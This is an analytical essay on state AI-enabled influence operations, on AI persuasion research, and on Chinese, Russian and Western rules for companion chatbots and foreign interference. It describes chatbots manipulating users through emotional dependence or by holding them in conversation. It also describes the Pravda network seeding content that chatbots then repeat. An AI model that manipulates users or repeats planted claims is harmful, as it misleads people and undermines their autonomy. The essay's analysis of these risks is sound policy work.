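Governments are using AI in covert campaigns. Much of the public evidence comes from OpenAI, which can see what its users ask for. On 8 October 2026, the company described one Russian and one Iranian operation in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*.

The Russian operators ran a "Social Research Center" in Latin America under a false identity. They hired local researchers, who produced most of the centre's published work and apparently did not know whom they were working for. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for fake recordings. Some of the resulting claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. The main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation.

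In the most successful case, the operators said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis. At least one school held such an event. A Polish news report about the event led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on people who profess support for Bandera, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

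AI played a modest part in this. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, and forging an email from a school authority doesn't require a language model. Their reports are also unreliable evidence of success, because OpenAI found that the operators took credit for events they hadn't caused.

The Iranian operators relied more on AI for the content itself. They invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles and pitches to editors. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles, mostly about the conflict between the United States and Iran. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write such convincing prose a few years ago. The operators also produced batches of social media comments, which drew few views or replies.

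Chinese operations have had less visible success. In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), OpenAI described two groups of accounts it had banned. One posed as ordinary Americans and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills, often with links to genuine news stories. The other attacked American tariffs and technology policy. Neither seems to have drawn much response from real users.

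OpenAI has an interest in this case, because it needs data centres and the second group was connected to accounts that spread false claims about ChatGPT. Its complaint resembles the Russian idea of a first-level threat, in which hostile actors damage the reputation of a country's AI industry, but OpenAI objects mainly to the false identities and calls the debate about data centres legitimate. An American who made the same argument about electricity bills would not be part of an influence operation.

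The poor results in that report don't show that China's efforts are small. An earlier OpenAI report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describes a harassment and censorship campaign in which Chinese law enforcement used at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on local machines. OpenAI learned of it because one user asked ChatGPT for help with the paperwork. Much of what China does with its own models will never appear in an American company's records.

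### Reach and effect

OpenAI rates campaigns on a "Breakout Scale", which measures how far they spread. The Chinese campaign against American tariffs and technology policy was in Category One, meaning it stayed on one platform and showed no sign of spreading further. The Russian operation reached Category Five, the first that OpenAI has disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The scale records who repeated a message or responded to it, but not whether anyone changed their mind. One outlet that published the Iranian articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but only some of them read an article, and nobody has measured what those readers thought afterwards.

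Reach also seems to depend little on AI. Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks* reports that OpenAI examined posts by the Russian network Rybar and found that their impact depended more on the accounts' reach and coordination than on AI-generated content. The October operations fit this pattern, since they did best when they used the existing audience of a real school or news site.

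Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, concludes that AI's persuasive power in experiments has not carried over to the real world. He argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency can use a superhuman persuader, the results should be visible by now. This is a reasonable challenge to the more alarming forecasts, but successful covert campaigns are the hardest to find, and the most persuasive format in experiments is a long private conversation, which leaves no public trace. The lack of visible results makes a large effect less likely but does not rule out a small one.

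An operator can also try to influence the chatbots that people already use. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, publishes huge numbers of articles that few people read. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims spread by the network in 33% of their answers. Some observers concluded that the sites exist mainly to feed AI systems.

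NewsGuard chose its questions to match false claims that the network had spread, and some questions were leading, so an ordinary user would get answers repeating those claims much less often. Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested four chatbots and found disinformation in 5% of answers and references to Pravda sites in 8%. They think the chatbots cite these sites mainly when few reliable sources cover a subject. If they are right, a government could reduce the problem by making more reliable information available, as British advocates of epistemic security recommend. Neither study measured whether users believed the answers.

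### Which assumption has the most support

The evidence is strongest for part of the epistemic assumption. Controlled experiments with thousands of people show that AI can change beliefs by making large numbers of claims, that people are bad at noticing which of those claims are false, and that truth has no reliable persuasive advantage when a model is allowed to make false claims. It is still conjecture that misleading individuals in this way would leave a society unable to find things out.

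Experiments give mixed support to the assumption that AI bypasses people's judgement. They give little reason to think that AI persuades through hidden tricks or personal profiles, but they do show that people accept claims they haven't checked, which many philosophers and some regulators would count as impaired judgement. Dependence on AI could impair judgement more seriously, but trials haven't yet shown that heavy use causes harm.

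The assumption that AI can destabilise a population is untested. None of these experiments or investigations measures unrest, panic or the stability of a government. An experiment on a whole country, such as Britain, would need a matching country without chatbots for comparison, and none exists. Researchers can randomly assign people to groups, but people talk to one another, so a rumour that starts in one group soon reaches the other. Isolating each participant prevents this, but it also removes the person-to-person spread that makes a bank run dangerous.

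Researchers would also have to decide what counts as destabilisation. A fall in trust in the government might be a sign of foreign interference or a sensible response to a scandal, and the Russian and Chinese definitions don't distinguish the two. Even with an agreed measure, AI would be one of many causes, including prices, wars and the government's own conduct. A study could compare protests or bank withdrawals in towns that received a chatbot service at different times. That would test the claim on a small scale, but researchers could not ethically test it on a large scale by trying to cause a panic.

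## Chinese and Russian rules for persuasive AI

China restricted emotionally manipulative chatbots before there was proof that dependent users are easier to persuade. On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued interim measures on human-like interaction services, which took effect on 15 July. An official at the regulator said these services might hurt children, endanger users' health or lives, weaken information security online and raise ethical questions (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). Russia's first federal AI law, which Vladimir Putin signed in July 2026, mainly supports Russian developers, and most of the country's limits on harmful influence are in other laws.

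### Which services the Measures cover

Article 2 applies the Measures to AI services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and communication style, and offer continuing emotional interaction to the public in China. According to a translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, such interaction includes emotional care, companionship and support through text, images, audio or video. The Measures don't cover customer service, question answering, work assistants, teaching or research tools if they involve no continuing emotional interaction.

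That condition leaves the status of general chatbots unclear. If someone uses a chatbot for spreadsheets during the day and talks to it about a failing marriage every night for a month, the nightly conversations arguably make it a human-like interaction service as well as a work assistant.

When the rules were still a draft, Singer and Sheehan (2026) suggested in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* that regulators might target a type of behaviour instead of a type of product. They describe a test proposed by Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps to write China's technical standards. A dialogue would count as emotional interaction if it met two of three criteria: the AI actively recognises emotions, the results affect its answers, and it has a "structured empathetic style". A customer service bot that detects anger and softens its reply would meet the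 first two, although it is not a companion. The final rules would probably exclude such a bot, because they require the interaction to continue over time.

Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin of Xiamen University still find the concept too vague. In *Precise Regulation in the Field of AI Anthropomorphic Interactive Services and Its Achievement* (2026), they recommend considering whether the exchange continues over many turns, whether the system adapts to one user's history, whether it offers comfort beyond completing a task, and whether its main purpose is a relationship. They would also list typical cases, such as AI pets and simulated relatives, and exempt game characters that only advance the plot. This would give companies more certainty, but it might not cover a general chatbot that millions of people use for comfort, because comfort is not its main purpose.

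### Two victims in Article 8

Article 8 lists what a provider may not do. Its first item prohibits content that endangers national security, honour or interests, incites people to overthrow the socialist system, promotes "historical nihilism" or violates socialist core values, an official list that includes patriotism and harmony. The same item covers pornography, gambling, rumours and defamation.

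Items 5 and 6 protect the user. Item 5 prohibits catering to users so excessively that they become emotionally dependent or addicted and their real relationships are damaged. Item 6 prohibits manipulation that leads users to make unreasonable decisions and harms their lawful rights and interests. Item 3 protects both the state and the user by forbidding chatbots from extracting state secrets or users' private information.

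The method of influence matters only in the provisions that protect the user. An AI companion that plays a grandfather and truthfully describes the famine of 1959 to 1961 could violate item 1 as historical nihilism without manipulating anyone. If it used guilt to make its user more loyal to the party, item 1 would not apply, and item 6 would apply only if the user then made an unreasonable decision and suffered harm to their lawful interests.

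Translations of item 6 differ. City-Yuwa's Japanese version refers to "psychological manipulation", while Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) and Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) have "emotional manipulation". The difference may not matter much in practice, because all three versions also cover other means. On its own, "emotional manipulation" might seem to exclude a chatbot that overwhelms its user with dubious claims but never plays on their feelings.

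The manipulation test in the EU's AI Act requires that a person's ability to make an informed decision be appreciably impaired, and that significant harm result or be reasonably likely. China's item 6 requires an unreasonable decision and harm of any severity to lawful interests. The Chinese test therefore depends on the quality of the decision as well as on how the chatbot obtained it. If a chatbot used guilt to make someone see a doctor, item 6 would not apply because the decision would be reasonable. An official also has to judge what is reasonable, which is easy when a user has sent their savings to a fraudster but much harder when a user has decided never to marry.

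Item 5 has a similar problem, because its translations disagree. In the City-Yuwa and Latham & Watkins translations, a provider breaks the rule only if it both causes dependence and damages the user's real relationships. Economic Information Daily uses "or", which would make either enough. If the first reading is right, the item gives less protection to a completely isolated user, who has no relationships left to damage, than to a married user who neglects their family.

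### What a provider must do

Article 10 forbids providers to make it a goal of their services to replace users' social lives, control their psychology, or make them addicted or dependent. A company that wanted only longer conversations could honestly deny wanting to control anyone, and would resemble the careless manipulator whom the philosopher Michael Klenk describes. Regulators would then have to rely on item 5 of Article 8, which concerns what the service does rather than what the company intends.

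Article 13 requires a service to offer calming words and encourage the user to seek help if the user shows extreme emotions. If there are clear signs of suicide, self-harm or another threat to life, or of a major financial loss, the provider must step in to help and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The rule on financial loss could protect users from fraud, but it could also lead a provider to call the emergency contact of an adult who is knowingly making a risky investment.

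To meet these duties, a company has to watch for signs of distress, which a manipulator would also look for. Xin Yanyan of Fudan University says in Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) that AI can find users' emotional weak points from what they disclose and influence their moods and decisions. Article 16 limits this risk somewhat by generally requiring providers to get consent before sharing conversations with third parties, and separate consent before training models on conversations that contain sensitive personal information. But it does not stop a company from using what it learns about a user when its AI talks with that user, so protection there depends on Articles 8 and 10.

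Article 14 bans virtual relatives, partners and other virtual intimate relationships for anyone under 18. Children under 14 need a parent's or guardian's consent to use other human-like interaction services. Providers must identify minors and switch them to a special mode with time limits and regular reminders of reality. Parents must be able to receive safety alerts, see a usage summary, block particular characters and limit spending. For older users, Article 15 requires only guidance, prominent warnings and prompt answers to requests for help.

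Under Article 18, providers must tell users that they are talking to an AI system, and must repeat the message prominently to anyone who seems dependent. They must also remind users to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' summary presents the reminder as a rule for dependent users, but in City-Yuwa's translation it applies to everyone. The reminder may help people who lose track of time, but it would not affect the political conversations in the British experiments, which changed opinions in about nine minutes.

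Article 19 targets manipulation more directly. When a user asks to leave, by voice, keyword or click, the service must stop promptly and may not hold the user back by continuing the conversation. This prohibits a companion chatbot from begging its user not to log off, and a regulator would not have to prove that the begging was hidden, impaired the user's judgement or caused harm.

Article 22 requires a safety assessment when a provider launches a service or adds human-like features, when new technology changes the service significantly, and when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Risks to national security or the public interest also trigger an assessment. The provider must report on areas including its safeguards, training data, crisis handling, complaints, the number and ages of its users, and their hours of use. The list does not specifically require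 the provider to test how far the chatbot changes users' opinions, which companies that sign the EU's voluntary code have to consider.

The fines in Article 30 are small. A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, can be fined between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), and up to 200,000 yuan if it has harmed someone's life or health. The maximum fine under the EU's ban on manipulation is more than a thousand times as high. But Chinese authorities can also order a provider to stop the service, and app stores must act against apps that break the rules. Where other Chinese laws set heavier penalties, those take priority. A company with a million users would probably fear removal from app stores much more than the fine.

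### From the draft to the final text

The regulator published a draft of the Measures on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January. Several provisions changed substantially.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any emotional interaction | Only continuing emotional interaction, with exclusions such as customer service |
| Manipulated decisions | No algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or emotional traps that lead to unreasonable decisions | No manipulation that leads to unreasonable decisions and harms the user's lawful interests |
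| Talk of suicide or self-harm | A human takes over the conversation | The provider intervenes and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Minors | Emotional companionship with a guardian's consent | No virtual intimate relationships; consent for other services under 14 |
| Older users | No imitation of relatives | Guidance and warnings |
| Training on conversations | Separate consent for all of them | Separate consent if they contain sensitive personal information |
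| After two hours | A reminder to pause | A reminder to watch the time |
| Fines | None in the draft itself | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan |

The human takeover drew early criticism. Singer and Sheehan call it logistically complicated and cite the legal scholar Jeremy Daum, who warned that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make the crisis worse. The final text avoids this danger but leaves more to the company's judgement. A provider might respond with an automated message and a call to the user's mother, which could also be harmful if she is contributing to the crisis.

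Singer and Sheehan also predicted that the regulator might soften the rule on training data, because almost all the companies use conversations to improve their models. The regulator did soften it, but the final text also added fines and a complete ban on virtual partners for teenagers.

The final version narrowed the draft's protection against manipulation and added to its list of political offences. The draft would have prohibited a misleading claim that led to an unreasonable decision, whether or not it harmed the user's lawful interests. The final version also added prohibitions on subversion, historical nihilism and violations of socialist core values, which the draft's first item did not mention. These additions probably changed little in practice, because older Chinese rules already prohibited such content, but they show that officials wanted them in a law about companionship too.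 In a slight move the other way, the final version dropped the draft's requirement that training data reflect China's fine traditional culture.

### Earlier Chinese rules

China's first rules in this area, the provisions on recommendation algorithms, took effect in March 2022 and focused on what reaches the public. They require companies to register algorithms that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and to assess their security, according to the law firm Han Kun. Companies must also let users turn off personalised recommendations and may not use people's habits to charge them unreasonably different prices.

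The provisions on deep synthesis, or synthetic media, followed in January 2023. Their first article lists their purposes, beginning with promoting socialist core values and then protecting national security, the public interest and the rights of citizens and organisations. As under the earlier rules, providers of services that can shape opinion or mobilise people must register their algorithms.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023. They prohibit endangering other people's physical and mental health. They also call for combating AI addiction, but Singer and Sheehan describe this provision as vague and say that no enforcement followed. The duty to uphold socialist core values was just as general until some months later, when the standards committee TC260 explained how companies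 should test their training data and their models' answers for illegal content. Regulators therefore worked out how to test for forbidden content well before they had detailed rules on dependence.

Rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025, with a national standard setting out the technical details. The 2026 Measures add to all these rules rather than replacing them. A companion app may therefore have to register its algorithm, label its output, screen its training data and avoid making its users dependent. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers two more texts from the same spring: binding rules on ethics reviews of AI and draft rules on digital humans. Latham & Watkins note that the ethics rules require an expert review of some high-risk work that affects people's behaviour, emotions or health.

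The concern with addiction predates AI policy. China has long limited how much time minors may spend on video games, and mobile internet providers must offer a mode for minors. Singer and Sheehan see the rules on human-like interaction as the first use of these anti-addiction methods on AI. This helps explain the reminders and parental controls, which resemble rules for games much more than military writing about cognition.

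### Enforcement and criticism in China

Chinese regulators acted against companion apps before they had special rules for them. In June 2025 they summoned the makers of Zhumengdao, an AI chat app, after reports that a ten-year-old girl had sexual conversations with the app and cut her wrist. Dong and Wang cite this as a Chinese counterpart to the American case of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with a character on Character.AI.

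A summons of this kind lets officials demand changes quickly without a trial, and Article 29 now expressly allows it when a human-like interaction service causes a safety incident or poses a considerable risk. Because such a meeting need not produce a reasoned judgment like a court's, other companies may not learn where officials draw the line between warmth and manipulation.

Dong and Wang also object that the Measures treat all service providers alike. A firm that sells access to a general model may not know that a customer has turned it into a virtual girlfriend, yet the Measures don't specify whether the firm has the same duties as the customer. The draft defined a provider, though broadly, but the final version dropped the definition. Dong and Wang would base the model company's responsibility on what it knew and could control. For example, it would have to act if it kept supplying the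 model to an app that it knew was harming users.

Dong and Wang also object that the Measures identify vulnerable users only by age. Under China's Civil Code, legal capacity depends on mental condition as well as age, and the EU's AI Act also recognizes vulnerability due to disability and social or economic circumstances. Dong and Wang want providers to assess users before giving them access to highly immersive features, much as banks check whether an investment suits a customer. People at higher risk would get time limits or restricted functions, and could ask a human to review the assessment.

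This might protect an adult with severe delusions, for whom the Measures have no special rules unless a crisis occurs. But the assessment would also give each company a list of its most easily influenced users. Dong and Wang would prohibit commercial profiling and discrimination based on the results, and they insist that the assessment isn't a medical diagnosis. The ban would work only if regulators could check how companies used the list. Items 5 and 6 of Article 8 already protect every adult, including those who are lonely but have no diagnosis, so the case for collecting such sensitive data is weaker than it would be under a law that protected only listed groups.

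Other Chinese experts are more positive. Chen Liang, who heads a school of AI law in Chongqing, told Economic Information Daily that the rules would encourage companies to stop maximising immersion and engagement. Xin Yanyan also approves of the Measures overall, but says regulators still have to balance users' autonomy against their protection. The call to an emergency contact tests that balance, because the company has to judge whether an adult can still decide for themselves.

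### Russia's AI law of 2026

Russia's Ministry of Digital Development published a broad draft law on AI on 18 March 2026, according to the law firm KKMP. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a presidential council on civil legislation objected to parts of the draft, saying they contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright. The drafters then removed a ban on cross-border AI solutions, a category of "trusted models" and the rules on liability for AI.

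The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed the shorter text in its second and third readings on 8 July, according to its official notice. The upper house approved it on 17 July, and Vesti reported Putin's signature on 26 July. The law took effect on 1 September 2026, except for some provisions that take effect on 1 March 2027.

*Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) reports that Russia's law has only 13 articles. It covers large general-purpose models with at least one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Denuo's detailed summary includes rules on state support, data, copyright and labelling, but no ban on manipulation, deception or emotional dependence. Like China, Russia therefore has a national AI law that could have dealt with persuasion, but it was written mainly with industry and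 technological independence in mind.

The law sets values requirements for two special categories of model. A "sovereign" model must be entirely Russian, while a "national" model may include foreign open-source components. Both must comply with Russian law and with "traditional Russian moral values". Developers of approved models get state support, easier access to data and entry to the public sector and regulated industries.

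In Denuo's account, a Russian company needs to pass this values check only if it wants the special status. China's registration applies to chatbots before a public launch. But the Russian government may decide where only sovereign and national models are allowed. If it required them in schools, for example, developers that wanted to sell to schools would have to satisfy the officials who run the check.

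The law leaves the government to design the procedure for the check, which will be difficult because the official list of traditional values includes mercy, patriotism and the priority of the spiritual over the material. A tester can easily check whether a model's answers insult veterans, but it is much less clear which answers about a career in banking would count as putting the spiritual first. Officials could settle for a list of forbidden answers, which would make the check resemble China's tests for illegal content.

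Denuo names the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek as examples of the open-source systems on which Russian businesses build. A Russian developer building a national model could therefore start with one trained to respect socialist core values and adapt it to Russian values. Some of the original model's refusals to discuss Chinese politics could remain in a product with Russian state approval unless the developer found and removed them.

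Officials presented the law partly as protection against deepfakes. The deputy prime minister who oversaw the bill told Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the government's newspaper, that citizens needed protection from them and that work on measures against deepfake fraud had begun. But the law only requires companies to give people the option of labelling AI-made audio and images. This can help honest users but will hardly stop fraudsters, who will not choose to label their deepfakes.

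More rules may follow. The Duma's chairman, Vyacheslav Volodin, described the text as a framework and said the Duma must return to its main provisions before the end of the year. In its report on the vote, Rossiyskaya Gazeta said the decision on which AI systems to ban was also left for later. The Moscow city news agency Moskva reported that the version passed at first reading also allowed separate rules for defence, state security and policing. The state's use of persuasive AI could therefore come under different rules from those for companies.

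### Values, foreign influence and platforms

Russia's security policy documents contain the ideas about influence that are missing from the AI law. The National Security Strategy that Putin approved in July 2021 has a chapter on protecting traditional values, culture and historical memory. It accuses the United States and its allies, transnational corporations and foreign organisations of attacking these values through information-psychological influence on individual, group and public consciousness. The wording is close to that of the 2000 doctrine, but this passage concentrates on foreign attackers and omits the doctrine's warnings about Russian state bodies.

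A Russian presidential decree of November 2022 defines the country's traditional values and names the threats to them. It warns that "ideological and psychological influence" on citizens spreads a destructive ideology, which includes selfishness, immorality and the rejection of patriotism and large families. The decree defines harmful influence by the ideas that people end up with, so honest arguments would not excuse a chatbot that spread this ideology.

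The national AI strategy, which Putin adopted in October 2019 and amended in February 2024, is less political. The amended text defines "trusted" AI as technology that meets security standards, follows principles such as objectivity and non-discrimination, and cannot harm people or damage the interests of society and the state. This definition could have been a basis for rules on manipulation, because a chatbot that exploits a user's grief harms a person. But a strategy sets goals for government and does not give that user a right to sue, and the drafters of the 2026 law removed "trusted models", among other things.

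Russian law bans hidden influence, though the bans are much older than modern chatbots. The mass media law of 1991 prohibits hidden inserts and other techniques that affect people's subconscious, and the advertising law of 2006 prohibits advertising that influences consumers without their awareness. These provisions resemble the EU's ban on subliminal techniques and apply regardless of the speaker's politics. They would be poorly suited to a companion chatbot that openly flatters its user for months, because the user can see every word.

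Most control over influence goes through laws on content. Since 2022, for example, Russians have faced criminal penalties for spreading what the authorities consider false information about the armed forces. A law of November 2024 prohibits "propaganda" for not having children. A chatbot's provider could get into trouble under this law if the chatbot gave an adult an accurate and balanced account of why some people choose to remain childless and officials called it propaganda. The law would not penalize the provider of a chatbot that manipulated a user into starting a family through guilt and flattery.

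Russia's 2022 law on people "under foreign influence" comes closer to regulating persuasion itself. It lets the state designate people as foreign agents, and it defines foreign influence to include both support from abroad and pressure through coercion, persuasion or other means. To be designated, a person must also engage in activities such as politics or publishing. But if a foreign scholar convinced a Russian blogger with sound evidence, the authorities could treat this as influence without showing that the scholar had deceived anyone.

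A Russian law in force since October 2023 requires websites that use recommendation algorithms to tell users so and to publish how the algorithms work. It also forbids using them to violate people's rights or distribute illegal information. The regulator can therefore act against an algorithm that promotes harmful material. But what counts as illegal depends largely on the laws about content, so for now Russia controls what AI systems tell people much more closely than how they persuade them.

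### How closely the rules follow the concepts

Ideological security has shaped Chinese law more than cognitive security has. Item 1 of Article 8 and the requirement that training data comply with socialist core values follow directly from it. The 2026 Measures show little influence from the literature on cognitive warfare. That literature usually describes a foreign attacker, but the Measures, unlike the 2023 rules on generative AI, contain no statement that they apply to foreign providers, and Latham & Watkins think they probably do not. The Measures are aimed at Chinese companies that manipulate customers to keep them online.

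The protections for users have other sources, and are closest to the worries about dependence in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 and to China's video game rules. Many would make sense in a state with no official ideology, and California's law on companion chatbots has some of the same features. But they also fit a broader Chinese view of the user. In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, a comparison based on the draft, Xin (2026) writes that American rules mostly leave relationships with AI to the individual and intervene in extreme cases, while China treats these relationships as part of society and its values. That would explain why item 5 mentions the user's real relationships, which matter both to the user and to a government worried about marriage and births.

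In Russia, the concept of information-psychological influence has clearly affected security strategy and policy on values. Whether Pashentsev's network contributed to this is much less certain, because the official vocabulary is older than the network and the 2026 law contains little that follows from the three levels of malicious use. Those levels concern the use of AI, or lies about AI, for antisocial ends, whereas the law covers where a model comes from, who controls the developer and, if the developer wants special status, whether the model respects traditional values.

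China has far more detailed rules than Russia to protect a lonely person whom a chatbot exploits, even though Russian scholars' definition of psychological security expressly covers individuals, while China's main concepts concern the nation's cognition and the party's ideology. In both countries, the rules are much better suited to accusing a company or a foreigner of manipulation than to accusing the state. A Chinese user who believes that an approved chatbot has manipulated them into supporting an official policy can complain to the provider under Article 21, but the regulators who supervise that provider also enforce the duty to uphold socialist core values.

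## Western rules on foreign influence and companion chatbots

Western governments mostly treat foreign propaganda and manipulative companion chatbots as separate problems. Security officials and platform regulators deal with foreign propaganda, while courts and consumer protection authorities deal with companion chatbots. If a foreign agency secretly ran a companion app that befriended lonely voters and then talked to them about an election, investigators applying foreign influence law would have to find out who ran the app. A user relying on the law that covers companion chatbots would usually have to show that the app had injured them.

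### Behaviour instead of truth

The EU's diplomatic service defines foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) as a pattern of behaviour that threatens or could harm a society's values, procedures and political processes. The behaviour is mostly legal, but it has to be manipulative, intentional and coordinated. Those responsible may be states, other groups or their proxies. The definition does not require a false statement. The glossary in *Disinformation diplomacy* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Foreign Affairs Committee, uses almost the same words.

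At a hearing in April, the committee's chair, Emily Thornberry, gave the example of about 1,300 automated accounts created in Iran that posed as Scottish nationalists, with photographs of handsome young men in kilts (Foreign Affairs Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). The accounts vanished when Iran's internet went down. When they came back, they talked about Iran's supreme leader for a while before returning to Scottish independence. Fact-checkers could do little about such accounts, because many real Scots want independence. FIMI does cover them, because they deceived people about who was speaking.

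This approach lets officials act without ruling on whether a claim is true, which avoids part of the objection to epistemic security. But officials must still decide what counts as manipulative and which values are under threat. The committee's working definition, in the same chapter as its glossary, leaves out the word "manipulative". Read literally, it might cover a foreign charity that openly coordinated a campaign against Britain's voting system.

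Behaviour that is mostly legal can still bring severe penalties. The Foreign Affairs Committee heard in Berlin that Russia had used Red, an outlet supposedly for independent journalists, to sow division in Germany. In 2025 the EU sanctioned the Turkish company that ran Red and the company's founder. Such sanctions freeze a person's assets without a criminal trial, although the person can challenge them in the EU's courts. A government that wanted to silence a journalist would find sanctions easier than prosecution, so the quality of the evidence of foreign direction matters a great deal.

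### What the largest platforms must do

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, they must assess "systemic risks", which include harm to public debate, elections, public health and users' mental well-being. They must also reduce these risks, for instance by changing how they recommend posts or labelling deepfakes. Independent auditors check whether they comply, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

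Under these rules, a platform that found the 1,300 Iranian accounts posing as Scots would have to delete them and also consider how they had gained an audience and whether its design had helped them. It would have the same duty if a British or French party had created the accounts, so it wouldn't need to prove that a foreign state was responsible. But the rules fit chatbots poorly, because they apply only to services that count as very large platforms or search engines. They don't cover a small companion app that talks to each user in private.

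Romania shows how uncertain such cases can be. In December 2024 its constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence services described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the winner, Călin Georgescu. The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok the same month. Romanian journalists then reported that a domestic party, the National Liberals, had paid for a TikTok campaign that ended up promoting Georgescu. The Commission could investigate how TikTok handled the risk regardless of who had paid. But because the court cancelled millions of votes, its decision is harder to defend if much of the campaign was domestic.

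In November 2025 the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief presented the European Democracy Shield, a plan that adds little new law. It includes a European Centre for Democratic Resilience, through which EU institutions and willing member states share warnings and expertise. It also includes a protocol for serious incidents on platforms, a network of fact-checkers, and support for independent media and media literacy. About half of the plan concerns hostile foreign actors, and the rest resembles Demos's programme for epistemic security.

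### Britain's foreign interference offence

Britain made foreign interference a crime in the National Security Act of 2023, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. A prosecutor has to prove three things:

- The person intended to interfere with something the Act protects, such as how people take part in an election. (A related offence covers recklessness.)
- The person used prohibited means: another crime, coercion or a misrepresentation.
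- The person acted for or on behalf of a foreign power and knew it, or ought to have known it. Intending to benefit a foreign power can also be enough.

A misrepresentation under the Act can concern the speaker's identity, and it can consist of true information presented misleadingly. The offence could therefore cover a foreign state's chatbots that pose as citizens, even if they state only accurate facts. Prosecutors do not have to show that a voter suffered significant harm, as a regulator would under Article 5 of the EU's AI Act. But a British party that ran the same chatbots on its own behalf would not commit the offence.

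The Online Safety Act, also from 2023, extends the offence to social media by making it a "priority offence". Platforms must assess the risk that people will use their services to commit it. They must also have an adequate system for removing such content, but they don't have to remove every example.

British officials disagree about how hard this is to apply. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for online safety, told the Foreign Affairs Committee that the bar is low, because a platform needs only "reasonable grounds to infer" foreign interference. Melanie Dawes, the head of the regulator Ofcom, called it a high bar. Both can be right, since Narayan was talking about the level of certainty required and Dawes about how many things a platform has to establish. A platform might easily infer that the kilted Scots were fake, but have little idea whether the Iranian state or a private company had created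 them.

A case from June 2026 shows why the third condition matters. The House of Lords Library (2026) reports that VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, accused the Israeli company BlackCore of running operations before the Scottish elections, but that it was unclear who had commissioned them. The EU's definition would cover such an operation even if the client was a private person, while the British offence would apply only if someone could connect it to a foreign power.

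### What Parliament found missing

Thornberry had trouble finding out who was supposed to deal with the Iranian accounts. She told Narayan that two other ministers had pointed to his department. Narayan replied that Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act, but he could not name a case in which a platform had removed foreign interference because of it. TikTok had already told the committee about an Iranian network that targeted Britain, so platforms do find such accounts, but nobody could show that the Act had made a difference.

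The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy also found the same confusion across national security, reporting in March 2026 that it was often unclear which department was responsible for what. In a reply the committee published in June, the government said that security "is not the remit of one department or minister" and that it had assigned lead departments for each objective. This arrangement may work well inside government, but it doesn't help a member of Parliament who wants to know whom to question.

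Secrecy makes the problem worse. The National Security Online Information Team, in Narayan's department, reports posts to platforms when it sees a threat to public safety or national security. Narayan refused to say how many posts the team had reported or the platforms had removed, because the figures might help hostile actors. That may be true, but the secrecy also prevents the public from checking that the team reports only what it should. The Foreign Affairs Committee complained more generally of a culture of overclassification.

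The committee called the foreign interference offence "unworkable in practice" because attackers hide their links to states, and it asked for an urgent review. It also wanted platforms to reveal more about their algorithms. Its criticism that the offence does not explicitly deal with "right wing propaganda being pushed by biased social media algorithms" is less convincing. A law that singled out one side's propaganda would no longer target behaviour, and a later government could replace "right wing" with "left wing".

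The committee's main proposal was a public counter-disinformation centre, set up by law and overseen by Parliament. According to Westminster Brief, the foreign office minister Stephen Doughty said in June 2026 that he could not promise one, but pointed to British sanctions on more than 150 people and organisations since October 2024. Three months later Burnham, by then prime minister, announced the National Centre for Information Defence. Martin notes that it could bring together work that several departments now do separately, but Burnham did not say whether it would have the legal basis and oversight the committee wanted.

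British institutions also disagree about how serious the danger is. The Foreign Affairs Committee calls foreign manipulation an "existential threat". Theorists of securitisation associate such language with demands for exceptional powers. Yet the committee's report quotes the Foreign Office as saying that much of Russia's output is poor and that few real users respond to it. Philip Rycroft, a former senior civil servant who reviewed foreign interference for the government, found "no immediate crisis of democratic legitimacy", but warned that the danger could grow quickly.

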